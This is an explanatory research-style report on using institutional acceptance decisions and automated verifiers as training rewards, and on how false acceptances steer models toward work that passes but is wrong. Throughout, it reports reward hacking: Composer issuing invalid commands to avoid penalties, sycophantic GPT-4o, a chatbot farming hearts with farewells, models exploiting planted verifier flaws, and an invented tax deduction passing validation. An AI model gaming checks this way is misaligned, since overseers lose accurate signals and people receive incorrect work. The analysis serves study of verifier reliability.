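# Institutional acceptance versus correctness when AI trains against audits and approval systems

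## How an institution's decision becomes a training reward

Tax authorities, product regulators, auditors and scientific journals decide whether to accept work that others submit. AI systems now produce some of that work, and a developer can use the institution's decision to train the system that produced it, counting acceptance as success and refusal as failure. But institutions accept some work that is wrong, so a system trained on their decisions learns to produce work that gets accepted, whether or not it is correct.

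Suppose a developer trains a model to prepare and file US income tax returns from clients' documents, and gives it one point for every return that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts. According to the IRS, software validates each electronic return and issues a notice within 24 hours, either accepting the return or rejecting it with an error message and the number of the rule it broke. TurboTax's help page *What does Accepted mean?* describes acceptance as passing an initial inspection of details such as the Social Security number and the dependents claimed. If the return claims a refund, the IRS looks deeper afterwards. An invented gift to charity could get through the initial inspection.

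### Acceptance and correctness

In this report, a gate is any institutional procedure that accepts or refuses submissions. Acceptance is a favourable decision by the gate, whatever the submission's merits. A submission is correct if it is what the gate is meant to let through: true in its facts, right under the rules and sound. A false acceptance occurs when a gate accepts an incorrect submission. Many institutions also run audits, which check some submissions more deeply, either alongside the ordinary decision or after it.

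Accepted work can state false facts, like the return with the invented gift, or state true facts and misapply the rules. Suppose the client really does work from a spare room, and the model deducts the cost of the room. If the client is an employee, that deduction is a mistake, because federal law generally reserves it for the self-employed. A competent reader could find this mistake from the file alone, but would need outside evidence to discover that the gift was invented.

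The remaining possibility is a loophole, where conduct satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) collects real examples, including one from American drug law. A patent suit by the maker of an original drug could delay approval of a generic competitor for 30 months, and makers found ways to obtain several delays against one application. In 2003 Congress limited them to one delay per application. Until then, a regulator who granted a second delay was applying the rule properly, and more careful examination would not have prevented the delay because the fault was in the rule.

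### The training loop

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer attaches a number, called the reward, to each output and trains the model so that outputs with higher reward become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes several responses, the developer rates them with reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

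In laboratory work an automatic check called a verifier often issues the reward; it is the counterpart of a gate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, set out the arithmetic of one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It scores each output against the others written for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from that output.

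Suppose the tax model drafts four returns for one client, and the check accepts three and refuses one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each accepted draft gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the refused draft gets about −1.73. If one of the accepted drafts contains the invented gift, training reinforces it as much as the two honest ones. Gupta and Joshi point out that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false acceptances. If all four drafts pass, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. A check that refuses very little therefore gives the model little to learn from, and most of what the model does learn is how to avoid the check's few grounds for refusal.

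Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *InstructPatentGPT* (Lee, 2024) gives a crude example. Patent lawyers narrow a claim with words such as "wherein", and patent offices grant narrow claims more readily, so Lee rewarded a patent-writing model for each such word. After 454 training steps, a sample claim contained three of them and was fairly readable. After 3,699 steps, the count was 173. By step 4,500, the model had broken down and its reward was zero.

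### Real decisions fed back into training

The most direct route from decision to reward is to log real decisions and train on them. The clearest public example comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

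$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25 per cent. The policy therefore learns to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

The model that Cursor announced in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent. The change is still a real improvement in a code editor, because bad suggestions distract programmers. But it shows that a model can raise its acceptance rate by attempting less. A tax model with a similar reward could do so by turning away clients with complicated affairs.

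Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and in March 2026 reported releasing new versions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in a live comparison the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. It also describes two reward hacks. Cursor had at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on hard tasks to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor found this through monitoring and changed the reward.

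Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and each hack in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for programmers, who have to live with the code they accept, but the argument applies poorly to approval systems. A false deduction does no harm to the software that validates a tax return, and nobody reports it unless a later check happens to find it.

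Approval from a programmer, or from a chatbot user whose thumbs-up OpenAI has used as a reward, comes from an individual rather than an institution. No developer has publicly reported training a model on the accept-or-refuse decisions of a tax authority, a product regulator or an auditor. Companies rarely publish the full list of their reward signals, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody does it. There are few technical obstacles, at least for tax, because the IRS already returns a machine-readable decision, with reasons, within a day. Based on experiments in simulated regulations, Liu and colleagues urge caution about feeding the outcomes of deployed systems back into training.

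### A simulated examiner

Institutions are slow to decide. And if a model drafts four versions of a tax return, the client can file only one, so the developer never learns whether the institution would have accepted the other three. To avoid both limits, the developer trains a second model on past decisions to predict the institution's verdict, then uses its predictions as the reward.

Lee's work on patents is the closest published work to training on a public office's decisions. Lee took first claims from American AI patents and labelled them 1 if they were the granted text and 0 if they were the text published in the application before grant. A small classifier learned to distinguish the two with 70 to 77 per cent accuracy, depending on the technical field. Lee then trained claim-writing models against this classifier. The share of their output that it predicted as granted rose in all eight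 fields, and in natural language processing it rose from 51.8 to 83.5 per cent. However, Lee inspected the claims and saw no clear relation between this training and their quality, and warned against treating the predictions as real grants.

The labels probably explain much of that. Lee had no text of refused claims, so the classifier compared granted claims with claims as originally filed. Applicants usually add detail during examination, and the granted claims were on average more than 50% longer. Length alone would have helped the classifier tell the two groups apart, and the generated claims did grow slightly longer during training.

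In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), one language model writes abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health while a second learns to judge them. The roughly 20,000 training examples come from the agency's public database of funded projects. The judge can learn from these what a funded abstract looks like, but they include no refused proposals, so they don't show what separated those from the funded ones.

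Meta has tested a predictor of approval on a commercial product, with approval coming from users instead of examiners. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million chatbot exchanges to predict whether a user would mark a message with a heart. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts. Meta then used the predictor as one of three rewards. When the predictor was given the highest weight tested, hearts rose by 28 per cent in live use, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training too hard against the predictor also produced a chatbot that kept repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell was an easy way to earn one. The ten earlier versions had not been trained against the predictor,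 and its accuracy on them did not indicate that this would happen.

Some simulated examiners guide a search without retraining the model that writes. *ToC* (2025) pairs a program that edits patent claims with a simulated examiner that assesses their novelty. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, trained a model on 24,445 review records from a machine learning conference and used it to discard weak research ideas before testing. The model correctly predicted whether the average rating would clear the threshold for 72 per cent of 100 later papers, compared with 65 per cent for human researchers.

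### Keeping the versions that win approval

Developers can select for approval without using it as a reward during training. A developer builds several versions of a system and keeps the one that wins the most approval. Over many rounds, the systems accumulate whatever features the approving party favours, even if nobody set out to train for approval.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, shows both mechanisms. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably contributed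 to the sycophancy, together with other changes. The role of selection is clearer, since OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts when it decided to launch.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest public counterpart to the tax model above, Tax AI, which OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built for the accounting group Crete. Accountants corrected its drafts. Daniel Vaughan's *Vertical AI Agents with Codex CLI* (2026) explains that these corrections became tests, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex revised the software around the model to meet them. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI曝光“自进化”AI！6周准确率翻三倍，Bug全自己修* (2026), states that nobody retrained the model and that its accuracy in completing fields rose from 25 to 86 per cent in six weeks. Tax AI was improved to meet the accountants'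 approval, which is a much better guide to correctness than electronic acceptance by the IRS. A firm could just as easily compare two versions by their IRS rejection rates and keep the one with fewer rejections, but no published account describes this.

### Why developers want such rewards

Decisions that people make anyway cost almost nothing to collect. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method. The system records a success when the user presses Tab and a failure when ten seconds pass without it. The developer doesn't have to pay annotators or train a separate reward model.

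Such decisions also come from outside the laboratory. Cursor's engineers found it much harder to simulate a user than a computer, and training on real users means they don't have to. Thrive makes a similar case for buying whole companies. ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings* quotes Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, calling the businesses it acquires "the right reward systems". OpenAI (2025) said it was starting with accounting because the work is high-volume and rule-bound. Neither company has said that the decisions of outside authorities would serve as rewards.

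Much professional work also has no answer key. No program can establish that a grant proposal deserves money or that a patent claim is both valid and useful to its owner. The decision of a review panel or an examiner may be the only verdict on record. The developer then has nothing independent to compare it with, so false acceptances are hard to spot.

RL also favors shallow checks, because it needs many decisions soon after the model acts, and the shallowest checks tend to produce decisions soonest. The IRS validates an electronic return within a day, while an audit of the same return, if one happens, may come years later. A developer who trains on the earliest decisions will therefore train mostly on validation results.

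## What a false-acceptance rate measures

A false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect submissions that a gate accepts. People often confuse it with the share of accepted submissions that are incorrect, which can be far smaller.

Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 filings, of which 900 are correct, 90 contain ordinary errors and 10 contain hidden errors that its checks cannot detect. It accepts 95 per cent of the correct filings, 20 per cent of those with ordinary errors and all of those with hidden errors.

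| Filings | Number | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Ordinary errors | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 883 | 117 |

The office accepts 28 of the 100 incorrect filings, so its false-acceptance rate is 28 per cent. But those 28 are only 3.2 per cent of the 883 filings it accepts, so the office could truthfully announce that about 97 per cent of the filings it accepts are correct.

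The error share of accepted work depends on who applies as well as on the gate. If $q$ is the share of submissions that are incorrect, $f$ the false-acceptance rate and $a$ the acceptance rate for correct work, then the error share is

$$\frac{qf}{qf + (1-q)a}$$

In the example, the error share among accepted filings is 0.028 divided by 0.883, or about 3 per cent. If half of the filings were incorrect, with the same mix of ordinary and hidden errors, the false-acceptance rate would still be 28 per cent, but the error share would rise to 23 per cent. A low error share may therefore mean only that most applicants are careful.

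The false-acceptance rate matters more for training than the error share, because it is the chance that an incorrect output is rewarded. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests the verifiers used in RL, defines a verifier's false-positive rate this way. Governments often publish the error share instead. US agencies, for example, must estimate improper payments in their riskier programmes. In *Improper Payments* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified seven agencies with programmes that reported rates of 10 per cent or more for at least two years running. Those rates leave out the improper claims that the agencies refused. In the example, an auditor who checked only accepted filings could find all 28 incorrect ones, but would not know whether the office had stopped 72 others or only two. If it had stopped only two, the false-acceptance rate would be 93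 per cent.

### Covert tests

In a covert test, an investigator sends in a submission known to be false and records whether the gate accepts it. This avoids having to work out afterwards whether the submission was correct. In *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025), GAO reports that the federal health insurance marketplace approved all four invented applicants for 2024, but warns that the results cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled.

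One reason for caution is the small number of tests, since a gate that accepts half of all false submissions would still accept four out of four one time in 16. The other is that the investigator chooses what kind of falsehood to submit, so covert tests can prove that a particular falsehood gets through but can't show how common that falsehood is among real applications. In the example, covert filings with ordinary errors would give a rate of about 20 per cent, and those with hidden errors would give 100 per cent. Neither matches the true rate of 28 per cent, which depends on the errors that real applicants make.

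### Two decisions on the same submission

An institution can also give the same submission to two panels and compare their decisions. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, did this in 2021, and its two committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of the duplicated papers, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

Disagreement between panels measures inconsistency rather than error. Two panels that accepted everything would never disagree, yet their false-acceptance rate would be 100 per cent. If a second panel independently decided the 1,000 filings with the same acceptance rates as the first, the two would disagree on average about 86 correct filings and 29 filings with ordinary errors, or about 11 per cent of the total. Both panels would accept all ten filings with hidden errors, so they would never disagree about those. The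 disagreement rate is a very poor guide to false acceptance because three quarters of the disagreement concerns correct filings.

The rate at which two panels disagree gives a minimum for the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections. If a submission is either correct or incorrect, exactly one panel is wrong whenever they split, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. In the example, this minimum is 5.7 per cent and the actual error rate is 7.3 per cent (45 false rejections and 28 false acceptances). This reasoning is weaker for a borderline scientific paper, where there may be no right answer.

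### Re-examining a random sample

The most informative method is to draw submissions at random and examine each one far more thoroughly than the approval system did. Because the sample is random, the results apply to the whole population, including submissions that nobody had reason to suspect.

The IRS does this through its National Research Program, which audited about 14,000 individual tax returns a year for tax years 2006 to 2015. *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) describes how IRS staff first compare each return with records from employers, banks and others, and look for unusual items. If a simple return matches those records and seems unlikely to omit anything, they do not contact the taxpayer. They handle returns with a few simple issues by post and telephone, and complicated ones face to face. The data take about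 three years to become available. The sample contains only filed returns, not those that the software rejected, so the IRS can use it to estimate how much accepted work is wrong but not the false-acceptance rate of the initial validation. To measure that rate, an institution also has to re-examine the work it refused.

Even a thorough examiner misses some errors. Suppose the office re-examines all 1,000 filings and finds every ordinary error but none of the hidden ones. It will count 90 incorrect filings, 18 of them accepted, and report a false-acceptance rate of 20 per cent when the true rate is 28 per cent.

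The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* describes a 1976 study that indicated how much unreported income the agency's auditors missed. The auditors worked without the documents that third parties send to the IRS about a taxpayer's income. When the IRS later compared those documents with the audits, it found that the auditors had detected only about 30 per cent of the unreported income that the documents revealed, missing $2.28 for every dollar they found. For years afterwards, the IRS typically multiplied what auditors found without such documents by 3.28.

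### Correcting for differences between examiners

Detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed in the late 1980s, uses differences between examiners to estimate what they miss. Suppose two examiners audit similar taxpayers, and one finds an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return while the other finds $500. The gap probably comes from the examiners. If the better examiner finds everything, the other misses half of the unreported income.

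Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, builds this idea into two equations. One predicts how much income a taxpayer leaves out, $E$, from characteristics such as income and whether the taxpayer runs a business. The other predicts the fraction that the examiner detects, $s$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends partly on who the examiner is. The audit records only the product, $D = E \times s$. An audit that finds nothing has two possible explanations, so if evasion and detection are independent,

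$$P(D=0) = P(E=0) + P(E>0)\,P(s=0)$$

The first term covers honest taxpayers and the second covers evaders whom the examiner missed entirely. Feinstein fitted both equations together, using random audits of returns for 1982 and 1985. He estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners in each year who had audited at least 15 returns in the sample. These rates varied widely and averaged about 50 per cent. Total evasion was therefore about 1.94 times detected evasion in 1982 and 1.96 times in 1985, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

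Examiners also differ outside tax. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than a returning inspector did on a second visit.

The method's weak point is that it needs a standard for perfect detection. If the better examiner in the example above really finds only 80 per cent, then the true average is $1,250 and the other examiner finds 40 per cent, but the audit results would be the same. Feinstein acknowledged that comparisons between examiners are more reliable than absolute detection rates, which rest on statistical assumptions. The estimated rate for the "best" examiners ranged from about 75 to over 90 per cent, depending on the model. One version also put detection slightly lower for overstated deductions than for unreported income, although tax specialists generally think deductions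 are easier to check because they leave a paper trail. Still, Feinstein's estimate of total unpaid tax for 1987, $83.7 billion, was very close to the $84.9 billion that the IRS had reached mainly from the 1976 study. The agreement between two different methods is good evidence that the overall size of the correction was about right.

The method also assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there. The IRS makes the same assumption when it treats its examiners' adjustments as correct.

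For 2014 to 2016, the correction raised the IRS estimate of income tax lost to under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the official figure comes from a statistical model of what examiners missed. The model can only estimate what the best examiners would find if they did every audit. If even they miss a certain kind of error, examiners' results don't differ on it, and the model can't correct for it. The IRS says the method probably falls short for income that is exceptionally hard to detect, such as income from offshore accounts and large partnerships.

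### Later failures

A product recall, a journal retraction, or a restatement of a company's accounts sometimes exposes an error that every examiner missed. These events can bring out evidence that nobody had at the time of the decision.

Offshore tax evasion is a good example. From 2008 the US government took legal action against foreign banks, and some of them handed over records of hidden American accounts. It also let taxpayers come forward and pay penalties without facing prosecution. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) identified 98 people who came forward after a random audit had checked whether they reported their foreign accounts. The auditors had flagged fewer than five of them. The group is small, and it probably leaves out evaders whom auditors had already caught, since they had nothing left to disclose. The researchers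 therefore also looked at the full random sample, where auditors had found offshore evasion far less often than the later disclosures implied. Among the top 0.01 per cent of earners, close to 7 per cent appeared on the lists of likely evaders that the researchers compiled from those disclosures.

Later failures give only a minimum count of false acceptances, because many errors are never found. The count also depends on how hard people look, so a rise in retractions may mean that papers have got worse or that more readers are checking them. A failure doesn't always show that the gate made a mistake, since a manufacturer may recall a properly approved product because of a fault in one factory. Later failures alone also cannot give a false-acceptance rate, because work that the gate refused has no chance to fail in use.

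### Past applicants and trained systems

All four methods measure a gate's performance only on the submissions it received at the time or on ones that testers invented, and this is their most important limitation for training. The 28 per cent in the example is an average of 20 per cent for ordinary errors and 100 per cent for hidden ones, weighted by how often applicants made each kind. Most taxpayers file once a year and have little opportunity to learn which errors get through, but a policy can make thousands of attempts against a simulated examiner and receive a reward for each. Repeated rewards are enough for it to learn without seeing the examiner's code, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes about verifiers. If the policy came to make only hidden errors, the false-acceptance rate for its work would be 100 per cent, even though the gate had not changed.

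Researchers have seen measured error rates shift this way in experiments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical tasks against a weak automatic grader, which gave credit for each criterion it judged an answer to have met. A panel of stronger graders found that about 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria did not deserve credit early in training, and that this share had risen by about 25 percentage points by the end. The share may have risen partly because the models had fewer genuine improvements left to make, but a measurement taken at the start would still have badly understated the problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that a verifier's published accuracy is usually measured on data that no policy had optimised against that verifier.

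A false-acceptance rate also doesn't determine how much a policy will exploit a gate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each of 64 prompts, and varied only how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Reward hacking rose as more prompts shared it. By analogy, a tax office whose false acceptances all involve the same invented deduction is probably more dangerous to train against than one that makes many unrelated errors at the same overall rate.

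## How training responds to random and exploitable errors

A gate's mistakes affect training differently depending on whether the policy can learn to cause them. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the submission is correct. For example, a tax examiner makes random errors if he passes one bad return in five, regardless of what is wrong with it. An exploitable error is a false acceptance that the policy can trigger by including some feature in its submission, such as a kind of deduction that nobody checks. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors can stop it and sometimes leave a model worse than it was before training.

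### Learning from a gate that errs at random

Youden's index, written $J$, measures how well a gate separates correct work from incorrect work. It is the acceptance rate of correct work, $a$, minus the false-acceptance rate, $f$:

$$J = a - f$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect gate, 0 for a gate that accepts correct and incorrect work at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts incorrect work more often than correct work. The tax office in the earlier example accepts 95 per cent of correct filings and 28 per cent of incorrect ones, so its $J$ is 0.67.

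Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when errors are random, the sign of $J$ decides whether group-relative training improves a model. Suppose that a share $q$ of the policy's outputs is incorrect, and that an output earns 1 if the gate accepts it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is

$$\bar{r} = (1-q)a + qf = a - qJ$$

With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantage formula given earlier yields these averages for the two kinds of output:

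$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{a-\bar{r}}{\sigma} = \frac{qJ}{\sigma} \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{f-\bar{r}}{\sigma} = -\frac{(1-q)J}{\sigma}$$

The difference between them is $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, correct outputs have the higher advantage and training makes them more common. For small training steps with learning rate $\eta$, the share of incorrect outputs changes at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[q(1-q)]^2$$

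When $J$ is positive, the share of incorrect outputs falls towards zero. When it is negative, that share grows until the model gets everything wrong, and when it is exactly 0, training has no direction and the model drifts. The size of $J$ affects only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The squared term makes learning slowest when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a model that never produces a correct output cannot start to learn.

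Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python programming problems. They treated the results of software tests as correct, randomly flipped them at chosen rates, and trained the model for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 separate problems.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs refused | Problems solved after training |
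|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction at zero, as the equation predicts. They are weaker evidence that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, because the runs stopped while the scores were still far apart.

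The two settings with a $J$ of 0.3 also show that accepting wrong programs did more damage than refusing correct ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Randomly refusing 10 per cent of correct answers lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while randomly accepting 10 per cent of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8. One reason may be that correct programs had a larger advantage under the verifier whose only error was refusing correct ones. At the start of Rad and colleagues' training, $\sigma$ was about 0.19 under that verifier and 0.44 under the one that only accepted wrong programs, so by the equation the advantage was more than twice as large under the first.

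Training tolerates random errors because it averages over thousands of answers, so a single wrong verdict barely changes the average. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares training with choosing the answer that the verifier scores highest. When the verifier flipped 10 per cent of its verdicts, choosing lost 43 per cent of the gain it could have made, because a single wrong verdict can decide which answer wins. Training had no measurable loss.

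Random errors do lower final accuracy when developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, as they often do. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty settles at an error share that depends on $J$. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues, with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model.

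Some results also depart from the theory. In work by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with flipped rewards on 40 per cent of questions, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 per cent of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the corresponding $J$ of 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from entirely random rewards, although the theory predicts no gain when $J$ is 0. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions.

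### Trying again until something passes

A developer can also exploit a gate without training, by having the model make new attempts until the gate accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this method has a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. The ceiling is the correct share of the attempts that pass, or one minus the error share defined earlier:

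$$\frac{(1-q)a}{(1-q)a + qf}$$

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of ending up with a correct submission after at most $N$ attempts as the ceiling multiplied by $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s$ is the share of all attempts that the gate accepts. More attempts raise only the chance that the gate accepts something.

The example office's error share of 3.2 per cent gives a ceiling of 96.8 per cent. A gate that never accepts incorrect work imposes no ceiling, however many correct submissions it rejects. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also proves that such a gate's false rejections only increase the number of attempts.

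Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve on programming problems by checking programs that had passed a short set of tests against a much longer one. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. More attempts could also do harm, because models solved the easy problems early and later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed the short tests was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, it was best to stop after five attempts or fewer with each of the four models they examined.

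Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes were more common among weaker models, whereas Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed more often. Both are right, but they measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the error share, which is high for weak models because they write many wrong programs. Iyengar measured the false-acceptance rate, which ranged across 17 models from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. A false-acceptance rate measured on weak models may therefore underestimate the rate for a strong model, even if nobody has trained the strong model against the gate.

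Combining several verdicts doesn't always reduce false acceptances. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A single judge accepted 50.7 per cent of wrong answers on average, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, voting reduced false acceptances.

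### Repeating the selection

Unlike resampling, training changes the model, so the next batch of submissions contains a different mixture of errors. In a simple form of training, the developer keeps the filings that the tax office accepts, retrains the model to imitate them and repeats the process. The share of each kind of filing then grows or shrinks according to its acceptance rate. After each round, the new share is the old share multiplied by the acceptance rate, divided by the total of these products for all kinds of filing.

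The example office accepts 95 per cent of correct filings, 20 per cent of filings with ordinary errors and all filings with hidden errors.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary errors | Hidden errors | False-acceptance rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 28% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 96.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 49% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 98.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 79% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 95% | 0.00 |
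| 4 | 98.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 99% | −0.04 |
| 50 | 87.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 100% | −0.05 |
| 88 | 49.6% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 100% | −0.05 |

The first round gives the same result as resampling. Incorrect filings fall from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent by rounds 3 and 4, because the office catches most ordinary errors. Nearly all the remaining incorrect filings contain hidden errors, and these pass more often than honest work. From then on their share grows in every round, reaching half of all filings after about 88 rounds.

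The initial $J$ of 0.67 correctly predicted that the model would improve at first. But it was an average over the errors the model was making then, and training removed the errors that the office was good at catching. By round 4, $J$ was negative, although the office had not changed how it treated any kind of filing. Rad and colleagues note that acceptance rates can drift as a policy changes and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment. They held the rates fixed in their experiments.

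The developer would get no warning from the acceptance rate, which rises throughout, from 88.3 per cent at the start to 97.5 per cent in round 88. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the general conditions under which training against an unchanging verifier raises reward while correctness falls. It also shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect accepted errors.

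In this example, hidden errors become more common only because the office rejects some correct filings. If it accepted every correct filing, the share of hidden errors would settle at 1.1 per cent. If it still accepted 95 per cent of correct filings but only 94 per cent of filings with hidden errors, the hidden errors would slowly disappear.

The figure of 88 rounds applies to this simple procedure and is not a forecast. Group-relative training takes steps of a different size, although Rad and colleagues' equation gives the same direction once only correct filings and hidden errors remain. The calculation assumes the model never learns a new error or spreads an old one to other kinds of filing. A real model might do both, and so go wrong much sooner.

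### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested exploitable errors by planting them in a verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for 500 steps with 256 answers per step. Software can always compute the right answer to these problems, so they could track the models' true accuracy while rewarding them with the faulty verifier.

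The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
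| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind when training ended. False rejections with a consistent cause also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the cause. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by padding its answers with repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

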